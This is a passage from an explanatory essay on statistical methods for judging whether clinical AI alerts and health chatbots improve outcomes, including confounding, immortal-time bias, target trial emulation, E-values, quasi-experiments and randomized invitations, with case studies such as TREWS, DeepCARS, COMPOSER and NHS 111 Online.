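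In one health system, 3.3% of the study arm and 6.4% of the control arm died; in the other, 3.6% and 5.1% did. The alert could not have caused these differences, because it had never existed. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, organ failure and lactate level, the odds of death in the control arms were still 2.21 and 1.6 times those in the study arms. The gap disappeared only when the team adjusted for whether a lactate result was already available when the alert would have fired. An early lactate test suggests that somebody had already begun to look for sepsis.

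Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that their critics had built the strong link between lactate and response into their invented experiment. Real clinicians would probably ignore an alert that went off at random. In the TREWS data, doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 73.6% of patients with quick confirmation and 64.6% of the others, a much smaller imbalance than in the invented experiment. The team repeated its analysis with extra variables, including earlier orders for lactate tests, blood cultures and fluids, the time of day, and how busy the unit was. The difference in mortality fell from 3.3 points to 2.7 (1.1 to 4.5).

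The critics' experiment proves that this kind of comparison can produce a false benefit, but not that it did so here. The reply fairly answers the claim of severe bias but leaves a lot of room for doubt. Doctors had ordered blood cultures before the alert for 70% of the patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, against 51% of the others, so many doctors were already looking for an infection. Adams and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a clinician's suspicion directly. A test order is only an imperfect sign of suspicion, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

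In the invented alert example, much of the false difference can remain after adjustment. Suppose the record contains a marker that correctly labels 80% of the clear cases and 80% of the unclear cases, regardless of the response. Adjusting for it changes the death rates from 14% and 26% to about 15.6% and 24.4%. The false difference shrinks only from 12 points to 8.8, and an analyst might take such a modest change as evidence that the result was robust. In TREWS, the estimate shrank by a little under a fifth. The remaining estimate could reflect a real benefit of acting quickly, suspicion that the orders did not capture, or both.

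Both sides have commercial ties. Two of the critics founded a start-up, Healcisio, and Saria lists an affiliation with the company Bayesian Health. Adams and colleagues themselves called for randomized trials, but later accounts are often less careful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that a trial of TREWS "showed reduced sepsis mortality", and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* also presents the lower mortality as a demonstrated result. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, however, mentions that confounding could remain because nobody randomized the clinicians' responses.

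### Deaths that come before the response

Sorting patients by what happened after the alert causes a second error, which would occur even if clinicians responded at random. Suppose an alert goes off for 1,000 patients, and 500 of them are randomly assigned to a doctor's visit twelve hours later. The visit has no effect. In each group of 500, 20 patients die during the first twelve hours and 30 die afterwards, so the true death rate is 10% in both.

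An analyst who sorts patients by whether a visit took place will move the 20 who died while waiting for one to the unvisited group. The visited group then has 30 deaths among 480 patients (6.3%), and the unvisited group has 70 among 520 (13.5%). This is called immortal-time bias, because patients had to survive the first twelve hours to get into the visited group.

The bias is probably small in TREWS, because few patients die within three hours of an alert, but it grows with the length of the window. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a 24-hour window. It studied DeepCARS, software that uses four vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest on general wards. In 2023, DeepCARS alerted staff at a South Korean hospital to 2,906 high-risk admissions. Staff reassessed or treated the patient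 within a day of the alert in 1,409 of these admissions and did not in the other 1,497. Cardiac arrests occurred in 15 of the first group (1.06%) and 31 of the second (2.07%). The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88).

If a patient's heart stopped two hours after the alert and no one had yet responded, the rules would seem to put that patient in the second group. A few such cases would be enough to explain the result. If eight of the 31 arrests happened to patients whom staff were about to see, moving those patients to the first group would leave 23 arrests in each group, or 1.6% against 1.5%. The survival curves have a related problem, because time was measured from the response for one group and from the alert for the other.

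Confounding could also have produced the difference. Park and colleagues planned to collect data on patients' other illnesses and initial severity but could not. Many of the patients without a response were admitted when the hospital's rapid response team was off duty and fewer staff were available. The paper reports that bad outcomes were ten times as common when staff stepped in after 20 to 24 hours as when they did so within four. The delay may have contributed to these outcomes, but staff may also have stepped in at hour 20 because the patient was visibly getting worse. Some of the authors work for VUNO, which makes the software. A randomized trial at several hospitals is under way.

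Companies that sell health apps can make the same mistake. Suppose a firm compares people who finished its eight-week programme with people who did not. Anyone who went into hospital in the third week probably dropped out, so the finishers will look healthier even if the programme is useless.

### Copying the trial one would have run

Hernán and Robins recommend target trial emulation, which avoids many of these errors. The investigator writes the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as existing records allow. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, recommends the method for AI alerts and notes that the protocol has to include both the prediction model and the clinical action that the alert sets off. An alert that leads to a phone call is a different treatment from one that leads to a bedside visit.

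The first step is to define eligibility using only what was known when the trial would have enrolled each patient. According to Nemati and colleagues, the TREWS comparison included patients whom the investigators identified as septic in retrospect. A trial could not have selected patients this way, because nobody knows for certain which patients have sepsis when an alert goes off. It would have had to include false alarms, along with any harm from unnecessary antibiotics and any lost staff time. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* gives a similar example, in which investigators include only patients who completed their treatment cycles and so leave out those who became too ill to continue.

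Time zero, when follow-up starts, has to be the same event for everyone. For an alert, the obvious choice is when it first goes off. For a chatbot, it could be when the user receives advice to see a doctor. Starting follow-up when the user reaches the doctor would reintroduce immortal time.

Assigning patients to strategies is harder, because at time zero nobody has yet responded or failed to respond. Suppose the two strategies are to visit the patient at twelve hours and not to visit. One solution is to make two copies of each patient's record and assign one to each strategy. The analyst follows each copy until the patient's care departs from its assigned strategy, then drops that copy. Patients who die before the twelfth hour count as deaths under both strategies, since their care was compatible with either.

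In the coin-toss example, 40 patients die in the first twelve hours, and the analyst counts all 40 deaths under both strategies. Of the 960 survivors, 480 have a visit, and 30 of those die. Because these 480 also stand in for the 480 whose copies the analyst dropped, each counts twice, giving 60 later deaths. The total is 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 10%, and the same calculation gives 10% without a visit. The doubling works because the coin toss made the visited and unvisited survivors alike. With real clinicians, the analyst must calculate the weights from the recorded reasons for visiting some patients and not others. If an important reason is missing from the records, the answer will still be wrong.

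Follow-up must last equally long under both strategies and count outcomes the same way. In-hospital mortality misses patients who die after discharge, so a death register would be better. A target trial of the alert itself would compare care with the alert to care without it. Emulating that trial would require similar patients from a time or place where the alert was off, not just patients whose doctors ignored it.

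Emulating a trial can remove design errors such as a misplaced time zero, but it cannot supply missing data. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) discusses RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated drug trials using insurance claims and compared its results with theirs. Whether an emulation succeeded depended on whether the claims data could support every part of the trial's protocol, not on the choice of statistical method. According to the paper, an emulated result with no trial to check it against is a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

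Published emulations that test an AI tool's advice are hard to find. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review of a neighbouring field, lists AI that reads X-rays among the possible uses for which it found no examples. Investigators could reasonably start with the data from the South Korean hospital, beginning everyone's follow-up at the first alert and making two copies of each record. They would still need the severity data that the original team could not collect.

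### Looking for effects that cannot be real

Investigators can test for hidden confounding with a negative-control outcome, one that the advice could not have changed but the suspected confounder would affect. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people to have their blood pressure checked, and those who do have 20% fewer strokes over the next five years than those who do not. The people who followed the advice may be more careful in general, so the investigator also compares the two groups' injuries in car crashes, which a blood pressure check should hardly affect. If the people who followed the advice also have 15% fewer of these injuries, much of the difference in strokes is probably due to the kind of people they are.

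Dividing the ratio for strokes by the ratio for road injuries gives 0.80/0.85 = 0.94. We can conclude from this that the advice prevents 6% of strokes only if carefulness affects strokes and road injuries equally, which nobody has established. Even if followers and non-followers had the same rate of road injuries, carefulness could still explain a difference in strokes, because followers could drive like everyone else and still smoke less.

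Investigators can also check a comparison for bias by applying it to a treatment known to have no effect. The hobby conversations in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues served roughly this purpose, and people who reported following advice improved more after those too. In *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, Fan, Yang and colleagues ran a more formal test with British medical records. They emulated trials of beta-blockers as a positive control and digoxin as a negative control, and compared four methods of adjustment, with deaths over two years as the outcome. A method that shows digoxin saving lives would probably also show a benefit from a useless alert.

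A hospital can create a negative control by running the alert silently for a few months before staff can see it, much as Penda did in the comparison group of its first study. It can then compare patients who got antibiotics within three hours of the silent alert with those who got them later. Any difference may reflect the type of patient or the benefit of early antibiotics, but the alert cannot have caused it, because nobody saw it. If the gap is three points both before and after staff can see the alert, the comparison gives no reason to credit it.

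### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Since investigators can never be sure they have measured everything, they can ask how strong a missing factor would need to be to explain the result. The E-value puts a number on this. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example of the useless sepsis alert, the risk of death was 26% after slow responses and 14% after quick ones. The risk ratio is therefore 1.86, and the E-value is 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86), or about 3.1. An unmeasured factor could fully explain the result if it were 3.1 times as common among the slow responses and multiplied the risk of death by 3.1. If its link to either slow responses or death were weaker, its link to the other would have to be stronger.

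The hidden factor in the example is unclear sepsis. It is four times as common among the slow responses (80% against 20%), and it triples the risk of death. If a factor is a times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by b, the largest risk ratio it can create by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a is 4 and b is 3, the limit is 12/6 = 2, which is enough to account for the observed 1.86.

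The true effect here is zero, even though the E-value is 3.1. An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away the observed association, not whether one exists. Whether 3.1 is high depends on what the investigator has left out. An omitted confounder could easily be that strong if the analysis does not account for severity, but is less likely to be if it does.

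The cardiac arrest study has almost the same E-value, 3.11, because its risk ratio of 0.54 inverts to 1.85. For the confidence limit closest to no effect, the E-value is only 1.54. Park and colleagues take the E-value as a sign that their result is robust to unmeasured confounding. But the study lacked data on initial severity, which can easily triple the risk of cardiac arrest, and the E-value does not account for immortal-time bias. They also report that matching patients on their estimated chance of a response gave a similar answer to regression. Both methods used the same recorded variables, so their agreement cannot show whether unrecorded ones biased the result.

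For TREWS, the extra adjustment left a 15% relative reduction in deaths, which gives an E-value of about 1.6 by the same formula. That seems low, because the groups differed by as much in their culture orders. Before the alert, 49% of patients without quick confirmation had no culture order, against 30% of those with it, a ratio of 1.6. Adams and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but another factor that was just as uneven and raised the risk of death by about 65% could explain the whole remaining reduction. A doctor's impression of how the patient looked might be such a factor, though some of it would already show in the vital signs and test results.

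### A matched comparison that trials supported

Comparing people who chose a treatment with people who did not can still be useful. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease in which patients gradually lose control of their muscles. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* describes a small 2008 study that reported lithium might halt the disease. The study compared 16 patients who took lithium with riluzole, the standard drug, to 28 who took riluzole alone. Patients did not want to wait for larger trials, and many persuaded their doctors to prescribe lithium.

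Some of the patients were already recording their symptoms on PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share data about their illnesses, and 348 members eventually reported taking lithium. *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online* (Wicks, Vaughan and colleagues, 2011) matched 149 of those who took lithium to 447 people who did not but whose disease had been progressing in the same way. It found no effect of lithium on the disease after twelve months. PatientsLikeMe (2011) had presented a preliminary negative result nine months after the original claim, before the formal follow-up trials had enrolled anyone.

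Those trials had similar results. One randomly assigned 84 patients to lithium or a placebo and found no sign that lithium slowed the disease, according to HealthDay's *Lithium Not Found to Slow ALS Disease Progression*. *Phase II screening trial of lithium carbonate* (2011) also found no benefit and raised safety concerns. Researchers later noticed that patients with a variant of the UNC13A gene, whose disease tends to progress faster, may have responded to lithium, according to MND Australia's *MAGNET Lithium Carbonate*. A new trial to test this ended in November 2025, according to ctis.eu's *Magnet Study*, but its results do not seem to be public yet. If lithium does help these patients, the matched study and the earlier trials were right about the average effect but missed a group that benefits.

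The matching worked largely because patients had scored their own speech, walking, breathing and other abilities on a standard ALS scale before they took lithium. Slides published by the National Academies confirm that the algorithm matched people on the change in those scores before treatment. Two people with the same score today can have very different prospects if one has been losing a point a month and the other three. ALS nearly always gets worse, so past decline is a fair guide to future decline. The site also had a large pool of possible matches, with data on more than 1,600 patients by the time of PatientsLikeMe's *Does It Work?*. Patients who took lithium also reported their blood levels of the drug, which is better evidence of use than simply saying they took it.

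The negative result is also more believable because the likely bias ran in the other direction. The patients knew they were taking lithium and badly wanted it to work, so they probably scored themselves too favorably. A positive result would have been hard to trust for the same reason. The original claim was also that lithium could halt the disease, an effect large enough to show up even in imperfect data. The study might well have missed a slowing of 5%. Wicks and colleagues did not regard their method as a substitute for blinded randomized trials.

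Chatbot logs meet some of these conditions. They contain the exact wording and time of the advice, so time zero is precise, and a large company would have millions of users to match. But somebody who asks about chest pain usually has no earlier scores, and the log may end before he decides what to do. Investigators could match him to another man of the same age who typed similar words, but they would not know which of the two was sweating and grey in the face. If only one of them goes to hospital, that unrecorded difference is probably part of the reason. People with illnesses that come and go are also harder to match than people with ALS, because they tend to ask for help when their symptoms are worst.

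The conditions are easier to meet for a long illness that people already track. Suppose users of a migraine app have recorded their headaches every day for three months when its chatbot suggests a regular bedtime. Investigators could match users who received the suggestion, whether or not they followed it, to users with the same pattern of headaches who did not receive it. That would avoid comparing disciplined people with everyone else, provided the investigators knew why the chatbot made the suggestion to some users and not to others. They would need everyone to keep recording for months afterwards, including people who had stopped using the chatbot. They could also check some of what users reported by linking it to insurance claims, as Eichler, Cochin and colleagues (2016) set out to do with members' reports of their diagnoses and drugs in *Exploring Concordance of Patient-Reported Information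 on PatientsLikeMe and Medical Claims Data*.

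## Rollout dates, alert thresholds and random invitations

Matching works only when the records explain why some people followed the advice and others did not. Investigators don't need such records if something unrelated to the individual patient decides who gets the advice, such as the date a hospital switched on its software, a cut-off on a risk score, or a lottery for invitations. Statisticians call a study that relies on a date or a cut-off a quasi-experiment. As in an intention-to-treat analysis, patients whose doctors ignored the advice still count as having received it.

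### Before and after a launch

An interrupted time series tracks an outcome for months or years before a launch, projects the earlier pattern forward, and compares the projection with what happened. The projection is a fair substitute for the unseen average of Y(0) only if the earlier pattern would have continued and nothing else that affects the outcome changed at about the same time.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used this design to evaluate COMPOSER, software that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It went live on 7 December 2022 in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. When a nurse opened a high-risk patient's chart, an alert listed the reasons for concern, and the nurse chose whether to notify a doctor. The team, which included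 two critics of the TREWS study, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

Before the launch, 10.3% of these patients died in hospital. The model forecast 11.4% for the following months (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), and the actual figure was 9.5%, so the estimated benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. But the death rate fell only 0.8 points from its earlier average. The other 1.1 points come from a forecast rise that did not happen. Some rise was plausible, because the period after launch ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. However, the model had data from less than two full winters, both during the pandemic.

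The alert may also have changed which patients the team counted. A patient qualified as septic only if staff had taken blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert could encourage both. The number of qualifying patients rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths stayed at roughly three every four days. The alert may have saved lives during a busy winter, or it may have brought milder cases into the count and so lowered the death rate. Patients' severity scores were about the same in both periods, which favors the first explanation. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency departments would avoid the problem.

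The recorded changes in care look small for such a benefit. On-time antibiotics went to 84.6% of patients, against a forecast of 82.8%. If the alert helped only in this way, timely antibiotics would have had to save every extra patient who got them. But some patients may also have got antibiotics earlier within the allowed time, and more patients in shock got enough fluids. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two sites.

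An analyst can test a time series by pretending that the launch happened, say, a year earlier and checking that the method finds no effect. The reason for the launch date also matters, because a hospital may buy an alert after an unusually bad year, and deaths would then probably fall without it. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, deaths rose during the twelve months before English hospitals received warnings about high mortality and fell straight afterwards. High death counts triggered the warnings, so regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern even if nobody read them.

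Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months because all their emergency departments used COMPOSER. They called for randomized trials at several hospitals. Randomized trials of other sepsis alerts have had mixed results. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describe a trial in four children's emergency departments where 39.0% of patients met the main treatment target with visible alerts and 38.9% met it without them.

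Researchers also still publish before-and-after studies. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compares a Spanish hospital's results since April 2019, excluding the pandemic, with those from 2011 to early 2019. Sepsis care could have changed a great deal over such a long period for reasons unrelated to the software.

### NHS 111 Online and the phone line

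NHS 111 is a phone line in England for urgent health problems. NHS 111 Online asks people about their symptoms on a website or app, and policymakers expected it to take some of the calls. Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, compared monthly calls in 18 areas over the two years before the online service arrived and at least one year afterwards. Their model was roughly

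log(calls) = a + b × month + c × online contacts + d × launched + season

where "launched" is 0 before the service started and 1 afterwards. The estimate of interest is c, which measures how calls changed as online use grew. For every 1,000 online contacts in a month, the phone line assessed 1.3% more callers (95% confidence interval −0.4% to 2.9%). The online service therefore did not seem to be replacing calls, though four areas did show a reduction.

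However, nobody assigned the number of online contacts, and a bad month for flu sends more people to both the website and the phone, which could hide any calls that the website prevented. The model adjusts for season but not for one winter being worse than another. The result also depends on the shape of the projected trend. Total calls rose by 0.8% per 1,000 online contacts with a straight trend and fell by 3% to 4% with a curved one, though the estimated fall was too imprecise to rule out no change.

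Turner and colleagues also found that recommendations to call an ambulance rose by 6.7% per 1,000 online contacts and recommendations to attend an emergency department by 5.0%. These totals include advice given by phone and online, so a new source of advice will raise them unless calls fall enough to compensate. They also cover only recommendations, not ambulance journeys or visits. In the team's survey, 67.5% of online users said they had fully followed the advice, compared with 88% of callers, and 31% of online users had contacted no health service in the following week, compared with 16% of callers. People with milder problems may have preferred the website, which could explain these differences. The team estimated that running both services would cost more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts moved online.

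Use of the website has since grown. It had just over two million contacts in 2019, but people completed 661,987 sessions in April 2024 alone, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* reports over 19 million calls to the phone line in 2019/20, and *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports 20.6 million in 2022. It is hard to tell whether calls would have risen more without the website, because the pandemic came between those two years and the website now covers the whole country, leaving no area without it for comparison.

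### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that got the software with the change in a group that did not. If deaths fall from 10% to 8% on a ward with an alert and from 10% to 9% on a ward without one, the estimate is

(8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1 percentage point

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the alert, the death rate on the first ward would have changed by as much as it did on the second. The two wards can start with different death rates.

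Adding a comparison group can make a strong result much less certain. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% fall in unexpected deaths after St. Michael's Hospital introduced an alert on its general medicine ward. That figure compares the ward before and after the alert was introduced. Kosmidis and colleagues report that when medical units without the alert were added as a comparison, the risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24. That interval includes both a halving of these deaths and an increase of about a quarter. The central estimate barely moved, so this is weaker evidence of a benefit, not evidence against one.

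Analysts can check for parallel trends before launch. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a study comparing 94 American nursing homes whose record system included an AI feature with 124 that used the same system without it. Sixteen of 18 quality measures improved more in the homes with AI, but only 11 of those 16 passed the check. Passing is reassuring but doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel, since a home that buys an AI feature may also hire better managers that year.

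The software must also not affect the comparison group. The same review includes a study of nearly 400,000 messages from patients, in which a model flagged urgent messages so that nurses could read them first. The study used the less urgent messages as its comparison and estimated that nurses read the urgent ones nine minutes sooner during business hours. But moving urgent messages up the queue moves the others down. If nurses had read the urgent messages five minutes sooner and the others four minutes later, the method would also have produced an estimate of nine minutes.

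### Hospitals that start at different times

When a health system introduces an alert in stages, the hospitals still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. Analysts must compare the hospitals over the same months, because deaths could fall everywhere as care improves, even if the alert has no effect.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 18%, alert on | 16%, alert on |
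| Hospital B | 20% | 18% | 16%, alert on |
| Hospital C | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Death rates average 16.7% with the alert and 18.7% without it, because the alert was on mostly in later years, when death rates were lower. Within each year, the rates with and without the alert are the same.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced an early-warning program at 19 of its California hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the program. Every hour, software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reached 8%, a remote nurse reviewed the record and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor.

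Escobar's team applied the same formula to records from before each hospital's launch to find patients who would have triggered an alert. Both groups therefore included false alarms, and follow-up started at the first alert or when it would have occurred. This avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison, which sorted patients by how staff responded. Patients died within 30 days in 15.8% of the 15,487 hospital stays with a live alert and 20.4% of the 28,462 without one. After adjustment for illness, hospital and the general trend over time, the risk ratio for death was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90).

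The analysis still assumes that no hospital changed in some other important way when its program started. Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the dates for the other 16 for practical reasons. A hospital whose managers were ready for the program might have been improving anyway.

A general improvement in a hospital's care should also have helped patients who never reached the alert threshold. Their deaths hardly changed (risk ratio 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which supports the result. But their admissions to intensive care fell by 6%, so something beyond the response to alerts may have changed. The team also found no clinically significant differences in the vital-sign checks or treatments that patients with alerts received. Escobar acknowledges that a broad change in hospital culture could explain the lower mortality. Even if the program did save those lives,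 part of the effect may have come from the rapid-response nurses, who were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a staged rollout without extra nurses. Three smaller South Korean hospitals introduced DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest software from the earlier comparison of patients whom staff did and did not reassess. Across 164,761 admissions, with adjustment, arrests on the wards were 21% less common and deaths 15% less common after the launches.

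Despite the staged launches, this was mostly a before-and-after comparison. The groups overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so Kim and colleagues left the calendar year out of their main model. In February 2024, most of South Korea's trainee doctors walked out, which may have changed which patients the smaller hospitals admitted. When the team matched patients within the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with the software (risk ratio 0.71, 0.57 to 0.89), but the estimate for cardiac arrests was too imprecise to be useful (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32). Matching by year cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at launch, such as the training that all ward staff received. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

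A health system that has to introduce software gradually can decide the order by lottery at little extra cost, as happened in the trial in children's emergency departments. Every hospital still gets the software, and the start dates no longer depend on which managers were most eager.

### Just above and just below a threshold

Many alerts go off at a fixed score. Patients who score 65.1 are on average almost the same as patients who score 64.9, but if the threshold is 65, only the first group gets an alert. Regression discontinuity uses this accident. Comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below it would make even a good alert look harmful, because higher scores mean sicker patients. The analyst instead fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold itself:

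effect at 65 = (risk approaching 65 from above) − (risk approaching 65 from below)

If the lower line reaches a 30% risk at 65 and the upper line starts at 22%, the alert reduces the risk by eight percentage points for patients at that score. This assumes that, without the alert, risk would rise smoothly through 65.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 9,938 patients at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65 on a 100-point index, an alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Escalations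 were calls to the rapid-response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The estimated change in deaths was −0.4 percentage points (interval −6.4 to 5.6).

The team tested the assumption in several ways. Patients did not bunch on one side of 65, as they would have if staff had altered measurements to trigger or avoid alerts. Age and other illnesses showed no jump at the threshold. Among patients from before the launch and from wards without the alert, for whom reaching 65 had no consequences, escalations did not clearly change at the threshold (+2.7 points, −3.7 to 9.1).

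The result is still fragile, because the interval began to include no effect once the analysis extended to patients more than nine points from the threshold. A wider range adds patients but relies more heavily on the lines having the right shape. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because staff decide whether to call the rapid-response team. If the nurse and doctor have just met at the bedside, they may see no need to call, so escalations could fall even if patients were no better off.

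The estimate applies only to patients who score about 65. A patient who scores 90 may look so ill that the staff need no alert, and one who scores 40 may be in too little danger to benefit from one. The hospital therefore cannot use the study to decide whether to lower the threshold to 50. Gallo and colleagues suggest changing the threshold repeatedly and measuring the effect at each new one.

The same method could work for a symptom checker that calculates a risk and recommends the emergency department above a fixed cut-off. Its maker would compare outcomes for users just above and just below the cut-off. Some users might change their answers until they got the advice they wanted, but the bunching test could reveal that. A chatbot that writes its advice without calculating a score has no threshold to study.

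### Inviting people at random

A company may not want to withhold a chatbot from anyone, but it can still decide at random whom to invite. Suppose 20% of people use the chatbot without an invitation and 50% use it with one. A month later, 60% of the uninvited group and 63% of the invited group are well. The invitation moved 30 people in every 100 to use the chatbot and produced three more good outcomes. The effect among the people it moved is therefore

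(63% − 60%) / (50% − 20%) = 3/30 = 10 percentage points

Of every 100 people, 20 would use the chatbot whether or not they were invited, and 50 would not use it either way. If the invitation affects outcomes only by getting people to use the chatbot, it cannot change the outcomes of those 70, so all three extra recoveries must come from the other 30. Three recoveries among 30 people is an effect of ten percentage points, but the effect could be quite different for either of the other groups. The calculation also assumes that the invitation does not discourage anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. Statisticians call an invitation used this way an instrumental variable.

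The assumption that the invitation affects recovery only by getting people to use the chatbot is the easiest to break. If the message says "Don't ignore chest pain", some people will call a doctor without opening the chatbot. If that alone produces one of the three extra recoveries, the true effect of use is 2/30, or 6.7 percentage points. The invitation should therefore give no health advice. The company can test the assumption by sending a third random group the same message with the mention of the chatbot removed. If that group does better than people who got no message, the message has an effect of its own. The three-point difference would still be a fair estimate of the invitation's overall effect.

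Dividing by 30% also increases the uncertainty. With 10,000 people in each group, the ten-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 5.5 to 14.5 points. With 1,000 in each, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points.

A weak invitation makes this much worse. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a trial in 35 American hospital units, where software identified patients who might need an interpreter and messages prompted their nurses to arrange one. The prompts worked like invitations, because the nurses could ignore them. In-person interpreters saw 44% of patients with the prompts and 41% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the prompts to estimate how interpreters affect patients' health would mean dividing the difference in health outcomes by 0.03, which would turn an uncertainty of four points either way into more than 130. None of the 15 studies in the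 review used an instrumental variable, although the review's rules allowed such studies.

### Experiments with millions of users

Suppose a company has five million account holders. It shows a banner for its health chatbot to a random 500,000 and compares them with another random 500,000 who see no banner but can still open the chatbot whenever they like. If about 2% of people have an emergency admission within three months, the company can measure the difference between the groups to within about 0.05 percentage points. If the banner raises use of the chatbot by 30 percentage points, the company can estimate the effect of using it to within about 0.2 points. If the banner raises use by only five points, the margin is about 1.1 points, which is too wide to be much help when only 2% of people are admitted.

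The company can also randomize features. When someone mentions chest pain, one version of the chatbot might ask whether the pain is spreading before it gives advice, while another gives advice immediately. The difference in later heart-attack deaths or hospital visits between the two groups is the effect of asking the question. Features are easier to test than the whole chatbot because everyone in the experiment is already using it. But this only compares two versions of the chatbot, so it cannot show whether either is better than a web search. It would also be wrong for the company to withhold a warning that it has good reason to think saves lives.

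The hospital studies were done without individual patients' consent. Ethics boards waived it for COMPOSER and the Korean rollout, and Stanford's board decided that the threshold study was not research on human participants. A random invitation is different because the company would assign it partly to learn from the result. American research rules let a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and would not be practicable without the waiver. A plain banner might qualify, but those rules don't automatically cover a private company that funds its own research. The company could still ask an independent board to review the plan, tell users that it runs such experiments, let them opt out, and agree in advance when to stop if one group comes to harm.

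Finding out who went to hospital raises a separate privacy problem. European data protection law allows companies to process health data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or some kinds of scientific research. If the company needs permission to look at medical records, it should ask before it assigns the banners. If it asks afterwards, people who enjoyed using the chatbot may be more willing to agree, and the groups would then no longer be comparable.

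The analysis needs very little personal information. The company could send a health register a list of people's identities and randomly assigned groups, and the register could return only the number of admissions in each group. The company already knows how many people in each group used the chatbot, so it could estimate the chatbot's effect on admissions without learning who went to hospital or showing the register anyone's conversations. The register would still have to protect the list and withhold any count small enough to identify someone.

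## Performance monitoring after the advice has changed behaviour

A deployer that never runs an experiment still collects figures every day. A hospital, for example, can see how often its software's predictions come true, how often staff accept the advice, how they rate it and how many patients come back. These figures are good for finding faults such as a broken data feed. But they all describe what happened with the advice in place, so they don't measure what would have happened without it.

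### Acceptance, ratings and return visits

Acceptance rates may be high because the advice often matches what people would have done anyway. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether judges at bail hearings saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it. According to the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. An acceptance log would contain only the first figure, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the software shaped three-quarters of decisions.

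Ratings have the problems described earlier, and return visits are also hard to interpret. A patient who does not come back may have recovered, gone to another clinic or died. Good advice can also increase return visits, for example when parents learn from it exactly when to bring a feverish child back.

### When success looks like failure

Suppose software flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under usual care. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is 40%. After the launch, staff treat flagged patients promptly and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. Measured precision falls to 20% because the software's warnings led to effective treatment, even though the software is as accurate as before.

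If q is the precision under usual care and s is the share of those deteriorations that the advice prevents, then

measured precision = q × (1 − s)

A measured precision of 20% is consistent with a q of 40% and an s of 50%, as in the example, but equally with a q of 20% and an s of zero. In the second case, the software helps nobody and has become less accurate, perhaps because the hospital's patients have changed.

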